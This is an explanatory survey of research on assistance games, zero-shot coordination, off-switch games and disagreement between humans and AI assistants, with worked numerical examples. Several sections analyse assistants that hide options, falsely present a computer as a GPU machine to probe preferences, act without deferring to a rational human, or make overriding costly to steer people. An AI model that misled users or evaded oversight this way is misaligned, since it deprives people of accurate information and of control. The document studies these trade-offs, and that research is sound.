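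(1 − ρ)/2 + ρ²

At ρ = 0.25 this is about 0.44, less than the 0.5 she would have earned without help. The advice helps only when ρ is above one half. Below that, the assistant should recommend the safe option, because she might otherwise follow its advice to the second choice and then ignore the recommendation that matters.

Shekhar and colleagues' planner could calculate ρ, but Dieckow and Murena's assistant has to estimate both ρ and the user's own policy from her behavior. Counting accepted suggestions isn't enough, because she might have chosen the same action without the suggestion. If ρ is 0.5 and her own policy would choose the suggested action half the time, she takes it 75% of the time, and in a third of those cases she is following her own policy. The assistant therefore applies Bayes' rule to the full mixture of followed suggestions and her own choices.

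In a simulated grid world, when users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, this assistant clearly outperformed one that recommended the optimal plan. It did about as well as an assistant that knew the user's parameters. The error that hurt performance most was overestimating how often the user would accept suggestions. When acceptance declined over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the critical states. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method with people.

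### Avoiding arbitrary codes

All of these methods adapt to a particular human. *Zero-shot coordination* instead aims to prepare a policy that would work with a sensible stranger. *Self-play*, the usual way of training game-playing agents, is poorly suited to this because an agent that practices only with copies of itself can settle on any code, including ones a stranger wouldn't understand.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but a stranger cannot know which, so the expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11. Both should pull the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the others.

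*Other-play* finds such policies by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. It maximizes

E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the expected reward of a pair and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, the card game with hints, it shuffles the colors. The highest possible Hanabi score is 25, and Hu and colleagues' agents averaged:

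| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, also predicting its own cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

They then recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies, so scoring well with similar agents did not guarantee scoring well with people.

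If the model in the first kitchen example records only how kettles and mugs affect the reward, the two first moves are interchangeable. A code then succeeds under one labeling and fails under the other, for an average of 0.5. Other-play therefore selects a policy that ignores the signal and always makes coffee, which earns 0.7. But real people don't regard kettles and mugs as interchangeable, and a robot that knew the person's habits would earn 0.76. Other-play deliberately leaves out such shared associations, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that strangers often coordinate through them, as when two friends who have lost each other in New York both think of the same meeting place.

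It also needs somebody to specify the symmetries, and it doesn't remove every private code. One other-play agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colors are shuffled. Treutlein and colleagues showed that several incompatible policies can be equally good by other-play's own measure, so two agents trained this way may still fail to match. A fixed tie-breaking rule solves the mathematical problem, but the players would have to agree on it in advance, and other-play was supposed to make such arbitrary conventions unnecessary.

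Language models can have the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the model DeepSeek V3.2 proposed that each player in a repeated lever game start with lever 1 and, if that fails, copy the other player's last choice. Two players who follow this rule will swap levers every turn and never match. Boutilier's players, who choose at random until they succeed, would do better.

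Newer models are much better at this. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write game-playing programs that would work with independently written partners. The models had up to two hours to test and revise each program, and could test it only in games with copies of itself. On six layouts of a simulated cooking game, separately trained other-play agents averaged between −11 and 62 points with each other. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs averaged between 130 and 218.

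Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written guide to a set of conventions that human Hanabi players use. They paired the programs the models wrote with a bot that follows those conventions and averages 21.05 when it plays with a copy of itself. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 without the guide and 20.25 with it, while the best conventionally trained agent scored 5.56. With bots trained on records of human games, the guide made no consistent difference across models, presumably because those players had not all used the same conventions.

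A written guide is much easier for the human than the codebook in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' second theorem, since she can learn a few rules and otherwise play as she likes. But all the partners in these tests were bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

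## What changes when the human also lacks information?

In most of the models so far, the human has known everything the machine knows, as well as the goal. The robot that knew which bottle to pick up first was an exception. But machines often know things that people don't, because they have read the log files or have a sensor in the right place. The human then has to infer facts about the world from the machine's behavior, while the machine infers the goal from the human's.

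Emmons and colleagues model this situation as a *partially observable assistance game*:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

Most of this matches the ordinary assistance game, with A for the assistant in place of the robot. The new parts are Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ, the observations that the human and the assistant can receive, and O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ), the probability of each pair of observations after actions aᴴ and aᴬ lead to state s′. The human still knows θ and the assistant doesn't, but neither necessarily sees the state. The game is a Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal pair of policies is as hard as the tiling puzzle suggests.

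The assistant's action aᴬ appears in O, so the assistant can influence what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant that shares her goal exactly can still have a reason to show her less. This happens in some games where it has private information to pass on, where it needs to learn her preferences, or where she makes random mistakes.

By their definition, an action *interferes with observations* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone with the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state, adding random noise if necessary. For example, a robot that tells the human the month in which the milk expires is interfering if it could just as easily have told her the date. The date is more informative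 because she can work out the month from it, but not the reverse.

Often the assistant has no reason to interfere. Suppose it tries to install software on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. It can switch on logging first without losing any points. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 points on average, so she doesn't run it and earns nothing. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 points on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches on logging, even though the log may show that the installation failed. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which earlier research found can reward a model for hiding error messages. They also prove that if the human's own observations let her work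 out everything the assistant observes, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions.

### Hiding the wrong answers

The result changes when the assistant has information of its own. Suppose the human wants to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics cards. There are ten versions in total, and she asks her computer to list the available ones. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can delete versions from the list before she reads it. She earns 1 point for installing an available, compatible version and nothing otherwise.

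If four versions are available and only one is compatible, the human has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list. If the assistant deletes the three incompatible versions, she always picks the right one. Each set of deletions is an interfering action, because the assistant could have left the list alone and anyone with the full list could cross out the same versions. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game requires the assistant to delete something. The human can install any version on the list she sees, without decoding anything or even knowing that the assistant has edited the list.

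The human can do better with the shorter list because it contains information that the full list lacks. If she knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell that every version left is compatible. The deletion destroys information only for someone who doesn't know why the assistant made it. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem in decision theory that extra information never makes somebody who decides alone worse off on average.

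Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies. An assistant's policy interferes if another policy would affect the world and the reward in the same way but give more information to a human who knows which policy the assistant is following. Deleting the incompatible versions counts as interference under the definition for single actions, but not under this one. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere.

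The idea of the proof is to take an optimal pair in which the policy interferes and replace that policy with a more informative one. The reward stays the same because the human can use her better observations to generate the worse ones she would have had, and then act on those. Repeating this replacement might never end, since there may be infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last. The proof therefore uses the optimal policy that leaves her with the least uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy.

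The theorem doesn't cover a human who doesn't know the assistant's policy. If she knows it, her beliefs stay *calibrated* even when the assistant hides things, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. This is why Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception". Without knowing the policy, she may take the shortened list for a complete one. This is harmless when she is only choosing what to install, but it could mislead her if she later needs to know which versions exist.

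The assistant could also tell her which versions are compatible. If it can send her everything it observes, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions. But Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. In practice, reading a compatibility report takes time, so they expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text messages.

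### A disguised question

The assistant may also hide information from the human to learn about her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers on a cluster to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around GPUs or CPUs, and a little about whether the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU computer and a CPU computer for her. Both computers available now are CPU computers, one Intel and one AMD. Getting her preferred brand now is worth 1 point, and getting her preferred type of computer later is worth 10.

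If the assistant shows her the real options, she picks her preferred brand and earns 1 point. Her choice doesn't reveal whether she prefers a graphics computer, so if the odds are even, the assistant earns 5 on average later, for a total of 6. If the assistant instead makes one of the computers look like a graphics computer, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. She gets her preferred brand only half the time, but the later choice is always right, for an average total of 10.5.

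They could earn the same 10.5 without interference by using a code, in which she picks the first computer if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she doesn't. An optimal pair without interference therefore exists, as the theorem requires. But she would have to ignore which of the two computers she prefers, and Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. If she picks the one she likes better, the assistant's best response is to interfere, both in its action and in its policy.

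The assistant would not need to do this if it and the human could exchange messages, because she could state her preference. But Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each would be a nuisance. Even so, this case is more troubling than the edited list, because the assistant gives her a false description of her options to see how she reacts. The reward function does not penalize misleading her, though most people would.

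### Leaving out the details

Interference can help even when neither party has private information, if the human chooses according to the Boltzmann model. Suppose she is running a command and must choose between two flags, which are options that change what the command does. One flag is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag.

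With β = 1, she picks the better flag 73% of the time when she knows that it is worth 1, and 99.9% of the time when she knows that it is worth 7. If she reads only the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4 on average, and picks it 98.2% of the time. The expected rewards are

Full page: ½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.862

Summary: 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.928

so the assistant should show her the summary. This depends on β. At β = 0.1 she is much less reliable, and the full page is better, at 2.60 against 2.39. It is then worth more to make her choose carefully when the stakes are high than to help her when they are low.

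Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't take length into account. Under the formula, she picks the worse flag 27% of the time even though she correctly understands that it is worth nothing. The advantage of the summary therefore depends on the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and it is not evidence that people choose better from summaries.

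### How much to hide

Deleting incompatible versions destroyed nothing that the human needed. To study cases where hiding options might do so, Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between five products. Each has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant can hide products from her. She then chooses from the rest using only the quality she can see, and β sets how reliably she chooses. She draws no conclusions from the absence of the others.

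The assistant should hide the products whose second quality it expects to be lowest. How many it should hide is easy to calculate for humans who always pick the product that looks best to them, and for humans who pick at random. The average values are:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees nothing, human always picks the best she sees | Assistant sees all five, human always picks the best she sees | Assistant sees all five, human picks at random |
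|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no information should not hide any products. An assistant that sees everything should hide two or three from a reliable human, which leaves her enough options to use what she knows. If she picks at random, the assistant should hide all but one, which makes the choice for her.

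The simulations cover the cases in between, with 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant could see the second quality of two products, it did best by hiding four products from a very unreliable human, even though she knew more than it did. With a more reliable human, it had to weigh the information it could convey by hiding a product against the information she would lose. Hiding products was more worthwhile when the assistant knew more.

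### A warning that sounds like a question

An assistant that can edit a list can act on what it knows without the human noticing. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) considers a machine that can only carry out its proposed action or ask first. If it asks, the human either *trusts* it and lets it go ahead, or *oversees* it, which means she can stop it. Asking reduces the team's payoff by c_ask, and overseeing reduces it by c_ov.

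The human knows her reward parameter θ. The machine knows ω, which describes the quality of its proposal. The expected payoff of going ahead is

f(θ, ω) = Σ O_ω(o) R_θ(o)

where the sum is over the possible outcomes o. The machine knows how likely each outcome is, O_ω, and the human knows what each one is worth, R_θ. Neither can calculate the payoff alone.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors can detect whether the bracket holding up the shelf is sound. The operator on the floor can't see this, but she knows how much she cares about each outcome:

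| Outcome | Worth to her | Probability if the bracket is sound | Probability if it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Item dropped | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Faster, but slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |

The retrieval is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The operator believes that the probability of a failing bracket is 0.30, so her own estimate is

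0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

Suppose the bracket is failing and the robot knows it. Asking carries a penalty of 100 points, and overseeing carries none. If the operator takes the question as a routine request, she still values the retrieval at +49 and approves it. The robot can predict her approval, so asking would only lose 100 points. It goes ahead without asking, with an expected loss of 840 points.

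Now suppose they agree that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing. When it asks, she knows the retrieval is worth −840 and stops it, so they lose only the 100 points for asking. Across sound and failing brackets, this operator averages 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271 points per retrieval, compared with 49 before.

Both arrangements are stable, like the good and bad pairs in the first kitchen example, so neither party can fix the bad one alone.

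### The two thresholds

The robot doesn't know whether the operator would want to stop the retrieval. Let b be its probability that she has the values in the table. Otherwise, she is somebody who would want the retrieval even with a failing bracket. (It is hard to imagine such a person in a warehouse, but the model needs two types of human.) If the bracket is failing and the robot asks, the team saves 840 − c_ov with probability b, and it pays c_ask either way. Under the agreement, asking is worthwhile when

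b(840 − c_ov) > c_ask

With the costs in the example, b must be greater than b* = 100/840 ≈ 0.12, and Tong sets it at 0.5.

This condition does not include q, the probability of a failing bracket, because the robot asks only after it has detected one. If failing brackets are rare, the agreement is worth less overall, but the robot should still ask when it finds one.

It is different for an operator who learns nothing from the question. She oversees only if her own estimate is low enough to justify the cost:

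(1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 < −c_ov

With c_ov at zero, q must be greater than q* = 430/1,270 ≈ 0.34, and her 0.30 is just below that. Tong calls the harm avoidable when b is above 0.12 and q is at most 0.34, because the robot knows about the danger and stopping would help the team, but the operator's confidence prevents the stop. An operator in a warehouse with a good safety record is therefore more likely to approve a dangerous retrieval than one who expects trouble.

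The agreement works only if the robot asks selectively. If it asked before every retrieval, its questions would give the operator no information. Her estimate would stay at +49, she would approve everything, and they would lose an extra 100 points on each retrieval.

She may also learn from experience if the same bracket stays in place. In this example, one retrieval with a failing bracket is enough to change her answer, whatever the outcome. A toppled stack or a dropped item proves that the bracket is failing. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a failing bracket, so it raises her probability that the bracket is failing from 0.30 to 0.46. But the team must first go through a retrieval worth −840 on average.

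Weaker evidence takes longer to change her answer. Tong shows that the expected number of retrievals before it changes is at least L/η, where L is the distance between the log-odds of her starting belief and those of the threshold, and η is the average change in her log-odds per retrieval. If she starts at 1% and η is 0.1, the change takes at least 39 harmful retrievals on average.

The robot can speed this up by asking, even though she will approve the first time, if she treats the question as evidence in later rounds. This is better than never asking when b is greater than b*/γ, or about 0.13 with a discount factor of 0.9. The threshold is higher than b* because the drawback of asking is immediate and the benefit comes later. Tong leaves open how a robot should best combine asking with letting the operator learn from outcomes.

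### When should a machine defer?

Tong's game builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows everything the robot knows, so if she is rational, the robot never gains by bypassing her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that when each party has its own observations, the robot can sometimes gain by bypassing even a rational human.

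In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human must decide using only her version number. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so together they earn 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. Running the old code earns 1 on average. When the code is new, she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0, which earns 2.5 on average. The overall average is then 1.75. The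 optimal assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, even though its only goal is hers.

She doesn't need to interpret the assistant's waiting as a signal here, because she would make the same choices from her version number alone. But in the warehouse, the plan fails unless the operator understands what the question means.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows about the state, some optimal plan has it always defer. If the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, some optimal plan has it never defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant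 should defer with both types. If she sees the full number, the best average score rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant should defer with only one type. When it defers, she can infer which type it has and, with the full version number, block the one combination that would lose 5 points.

Letting the assistant send a few messages can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the optimal assistant always defers, but hardly ever does once it is allowed one additional message. If the assistant can send everything it observes, at least one optimal plan again has it always defer.

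Garber and colleagues argue that less deference can be a problem even though these plans earn the most reward, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. An error in the machine's probabilities would also matter more when nobody else checks the decision. Their model covers a single round in which asking questions doesn't reduce the payoff, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

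### A human who is still finding out

Chan and colleagues use a *multi-armed bandit* to study people who, unlike the warehouse operator, have to discover their preferences. In this problem, named after slot machines, each arm pays out with its own unknown probability, and a player has to find the best arm by trying them.

In the *assistive* version, the human requests an arm and the robot pulls either that one or another. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests. Suppose she is trying four new teas. Each morning she asks for one, the robot serves that one or another, and only she knows whether she enjoyed it.

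If a person knows her favorite tea but sometimes asks for another by mistake, the robot can serve whichever tea she has requested most often. Its total expected loss will stay below a fixed limit, however many mornings pass. If she is still learning what she likes, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose her first cup of what would be her favorite tea is bad, and she asks for another tea from then on. The robot keeps serving the other tea, so she never gets a reason to change her mind.

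The robot can prevent this by occasionally serving a tea she didn't ask for. Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often requests the tea with the best record so far, and the robot keeps serving every tea at longer and longer intervals, the share of mornings when she gets the wrong tea falls towards zero.

A person who learns poorly on her own can still be easy for a robot to help. Imagine someone trying to find her favorite tea with a simple strategy called *win-stay-lose-shift*, in which she asks for the same tea again after a good cup and switches at random after a bad one. On her own, she would abandon even the best tea whenever it disappointed her. But if a robot hears her requests and chooses the tea, it can tell from each request whether she enjoyed the last cup, so it can choose as well as a perfect learner who could taste the tea.

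Chan and colleagues simulated this with four arms and 50 rounds. Compared with always pulling the best arm, the pair lost 3.5 points on average, while the best strategy without help lost 3.2. Across the strategies they tried, the more the early requests revealed about the best arm, the less the pair lost.

They also tested robots with the wrong idea of how the human learns. The figures show how the robot's help changed her total reward over the 50 rounds:

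| How she chooses | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests each arm as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors arms that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot did harm in four of the five cases when it assumed that the human already knew her preferences. No robot could help the nearly optimal learner much, and this one did her slight harm because its training was only approximate. A robot that assumed everyone usually requests the arm that has done best so far helped all four weaker learners, so a rough model of learning may be good enough for some purposes. But these strategies were all simulated, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people's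 real strategies may differ.

When the robot had to choose between pulling an arm itself and letting the human pull one, it typically learned to try all the arms first so that the human could find out what they were like, then watch which ones she chose, and finally take over.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extended the model to people who avoid risk, in a setting where the robot can see the rewards. The robot treats risk aversion as a bias and corrects for it, but some people may prefer a more reliable reward.

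### When there is no favorite

Even with more experience, the human may not come to prefer one drink over the other. Tea may help her sleep and coffee may help her work, and she may have no fixed way to weigh sleep against work. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that machines should allow for such *incomplete* preferences.

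The argument starts from a version of the off-switch game in which the robot learns what the human wants from her past choices. The robot loses nothing by deferring to her if she is fully rational, but it does better by deciding for itself if she sometimes makes mistakes and it is certain about what she wants. In 1,000 simulated cases with noisy choices, a robot that used a single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

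People who must choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look to the robot like someone who makes mistakes, which can weaken its reason to defer to her. They point out that developers who use RLHF usually force such choices by not letting people answer that they can't compare two outputs.

Their remedy is to let her decline to choose, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. In one example, a person judges three options on two scales. The first option scores 9.47 and 3.05, the second 9.10 and 8.88, and the third 7.25 and 1.79. The first is better than the third on both scales, so she can rank those two. It is better than the second on only one scale, so she keeps both the first and the second.

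This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between the first two options, a small improvement to the first would make her choose it. But if its score rose from 9.47 to 9.60, its score on the other scale would still be lower, so she couldn't rank them. A machine could offer small improvements like this to find out whether she is indifferent or cannot compare the options.

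## What if the two disagree about how the world works?

The human and the robot agree on what good and bad milk are worth, but they still disagree about the steam wand in the kitchen. The human expects it to scald the milk with probability 0.6 and the robot with probability 0.1, and neither has an observation that would change the other's estimate.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues designed the *multi-view decision process* for this kind of disagreement:

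G = ⟨S, A, σ₁, σ₂, μ₁, μ₂, ρ, γ⟩

S is the set of states, A the set of joint actions, ρ the shared reward, between 0 and 1 per step, and γ the discount factor. Each party has its own starting distribution, σ₁ or σ₂, and its own transition probabilities, μ₁ for the machine and μ₂ for the human. Party i therefore expects a pair of policies to earn

uᵢ(π₁, π₂) = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(sₜ)]

where the expectation uses μᵢ. Both would give the same score to any sequence of states, but they expect different sequences.

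Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that μ₁ is correct. The machine commits to a policy for the whole task, then the human sees that policy and plays her best response under μ₂. Economists call this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*. Few people can calculate a best response, but the model is meant to describe how the human acts after she has adapted to the machine. Kleine Büning and colleagues use the same order of moves in their maze, but there both parties know the transition probabilities.

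Two agents can have different transition probabilities without either being wrong. In *Optimizing delegation between human and AI collaborative agents* (2023), a manager hands control to one of two agents that may move differently between the same states. For example, one can go straight from state 1 to state 2, while the other has to go through state 4. Both transition functions are correct because they describe different abilities, whereas those in a multi-view decision process are competing predictions of the same event.

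### Steering with a milk jug

Suppose the robot can also steam the milk gently, which makes it lukewarm and worth 0.8. The robot is sure that gentle steaming never scalds milk, but the human thinks it does so with probability 0.4. She can also take the jug away and have her milk cold, but the trouble of doing so subtracts 0.05 from the value of the outcome.

| What happens | Worth by the robot's model | Worth by the human's model |
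|---|---|---|
| Robot steams at full power | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Robot steams gently | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Robot serves the milk cold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Human takes the jug and has cold milk | 0.45 | 0.45 |

By the robot's model, they should steam at full power and earn 0.9. A naive robot assumes that she agrees, so it commits to full power. She prefers 0.45 to 0.40, so she takes the jug, and they earn 0.45.

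A robot that knows her model can steam gently instead. She would rather have that than take the jug, so they earn 0.8. The robot can do slightly better by choosing at random, if she has to decide whether to take the jug before she knows which kind of steaming she will get. If it uses full power with probability x, she leaves the jug alone as long as

0.40x + 0.48(1 − x) ≥ 0.45

which means that x can be as high as 0.375. The pair then earns 0.8375. (At exactly 0.375 she is indifferent, so a cautious robot would stay just below it.)

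The three results come in the same order in every multi-view decision process, allowing for ties. Let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the best joint policy by the machine's model, π₁* the machine's best commitment, and B(π₁) the human's best response by her own model. Then

u₁(π̄₁, π̄₂) ≥ u₁(π₁*, B(π₁*)) ≥ u₁(π̄₁, B(π̄₁))

The best joint policy ranks first because no pair of policies can beat it. The best commitment is at least as good as the naive one because the machine could have chosen the naive one.

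### A bound of 760 points out of 20

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that a naive machine loses at most

2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best joint policy. To find ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖, take each state and joint action, add up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every possible next state, and keep the largest total. For the steam wand at full power, the probabilities of scalding differ by 0.5 and so do the probabilities of not scalding, so the total is 1.

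In a long task with γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's simulations, the bound is then 760 points. But the reward is never more than 1 per step, so the whole task can't be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The bound is useful only if ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ is below about 0.026. For an event with two possible outcomes, this means the two parties' probabilities must differ by less than about 1.3 percentage points.

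A refined bound depends on how far the human's response differs from the one the robot's plan calls for, and on how much her actions can affect the next state. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.02 to the kettle blowing a fuse and she assigns 0.05. The simple bound is about 46 points, still more than the task is worth. If she switches the kettle on anyway, the refined bound is zero, because the disagreement doesn't change what she does and so doesn't affect the result.

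Dimitrakakis and colleagues' paper also gives a condition under which knowing the human's model is sure to help. The machine has more room to improve on the naive policy if the human strongly prefers her current response to any other, and if the machine's actions affect the world more than she realizes. One conference reviewer complained that the paper gave no intuition for how tight these quantities are, and another couldn't tell whether the bounds were non-trivial.

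### When a disagreement works like a conflict

A lamp with two switches shows why planning around a disagreement can be so hard. A human and a robot each control one switch, and both want the lamp on. The robot is certain that the lamp lights when the switches are in the same position, while the human is certain that it lights when they are in different positions. The robot therefore wants to match the human's switch, and she wants to set hers opposite to the robot's. Although they have the same goal, they act like opponents in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't.

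The lamp is one case of a general result. In a *general-sum* game, the players' interests may coincide, conflict or do some of each. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time procedure can turn any two-player general-sum stochastic game into a multi-view decision process. Letchford and colleagues showed in 2012 that finding the best strategy to commit to in such games is NP-hard. Planning for a multi-view decision process must therefore be NP-hard too, since a fast method for it would also solve those games quickly. If the two models are the same, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which is much easier.

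The equivalence depends on the human's beliefs staying fixed. A real person would look at the lamp and probably change her mind after a few tries, but people whose interests conflict can't resolve their conflict this way.

The robot's best policy may also depend on how the two of them reached the present state, whereas in an ordinary MDP the present state is always enough to choose the best action. Suppose the human can't take the jug back once it is under the wand, but on most mornings she first has to get it out of the fridge. If she leaves it there, she drinks her coffee black, which is worth 0.45. She will fetch the jug only if the robot has promised to use full power no more than 37.5% of the time. On other mornings the jug is already under the wand, and the robot can simply use full power. The state is the same in both cases, a full jug under the wand, but the robot should act differently.

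### Working backwards

Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate method, *backward induction*. It starts at the last step of the task and works towards the first:

1. For every state and joint action, calculate the value by each party's model: Qᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = ρ(s) + γ Σ μᵢ(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) Vᵢ(s′), where Vᵢ(s′) comes from the step just solved.
2. Choose one of the human's actions, a₂. Find the probabilities for the machine's actions that maximize Σ π₁(a₁ | s) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂), subject to the condition that a₂ is at least as good for the human, by Q₂, as anything else she could do.
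3. Repeat this for each of her actions and keep the result that is best for the machine.
4. Record what that result is worth by each model, and move back one step.

The second step is a *linear program*, in which both the quantity to maximize and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve linear programs quickly. In the original jug example, the program for "leave the jug alone" gives the mixture with 37.5% full power, worth 0.8375. The program for "take the jug" gives a value of 0.45, so the algorithm keeps the mixture.

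In the fridge example, though, the algorithm fails badly. At the last step the jug is under the wand and the human can't interfere, so the algorithm chooses full power. One step earlier, the human expects 0.40 if she fetches the jug and 0.45 if she doesn't, so she leaves it in the fridge. The pair earns 0.45, when a binding promise from the robot could have earned them almost 0.84. The algorithm can't make one because it chooses each later action without considering how that action affects the human's earlier decisions.

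Dimitrakakis and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to continue may depend on earlier decisions. One reviewer objected that they give no guarantee of how close the algorithm comes to the best commitment. Another doubted that backward induction could pass back a single value for each state, because general-sum games often have several equilibria with different values.

### The highway and the shelter

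To test the algorithm, Dimitrakakis and colleagues turned ordinary MDPs into *intervention games*. The machine is in control, and at each step the human can do nothing or override it and incur a penalty. The jug example is an intervention game with a single step.

In the highway simulation, faster lanes are riskier, and the human overestimates the probability of an accident, so she prefers a slower lane than she should. In the other simulation, the pair collects food on a five-by-five grid while maintaining a shelter that can collapse. The human thinks that diagonal moves go wrong more often than they do. Each task lasted 100 steps. The researchers separately varied the size of the human's error and the penalty for overriding.

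Machines that planned with the human's actual model did considerably better than a naive machine that assumed her model was the same as its own. They also did better than a machine that followed her mistaken model. Of these machines, those that randomized their choice of action did slightly better than those that always chose the same action in a given state.

When the penalty for overriding was small, the naive machine did worse than full human control. The human kept overriding it, so the pair followed her plan anyway but incurred a penalty for each intervention, which a machine that followed her plan from the start would have avoided. Similarly, in the jug example, the pair scores 0.5 if the robot serves the milk cold, as she wants, but 0.45 if she has to take the jug.

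As the penalty for overriding rose, the human interfered less, and every machine except the one that followed her mistaken model came closer to the best joint policy. In the jug task, she accepts full power once the penalty exceeds 0.1, and the naive robot earns the full 0.9. The highway results are harder to interpret because the same parameter also set the penalty for driving slowly. Because the humans in both tasks were programs that calculated exact best responses, the simulations don't show how real drivers would react.

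### What if the human is right?

Making the machine harder to override improves these results only because the model assumes the machine is right. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, a note on steering in human-AI teams, describes how an AI system can influence a person by making some actions take more effort or by changing how much effect her actions seem to have. According to the note, such a strategy is, in machine-learning terms, an adversarial attack on the human.

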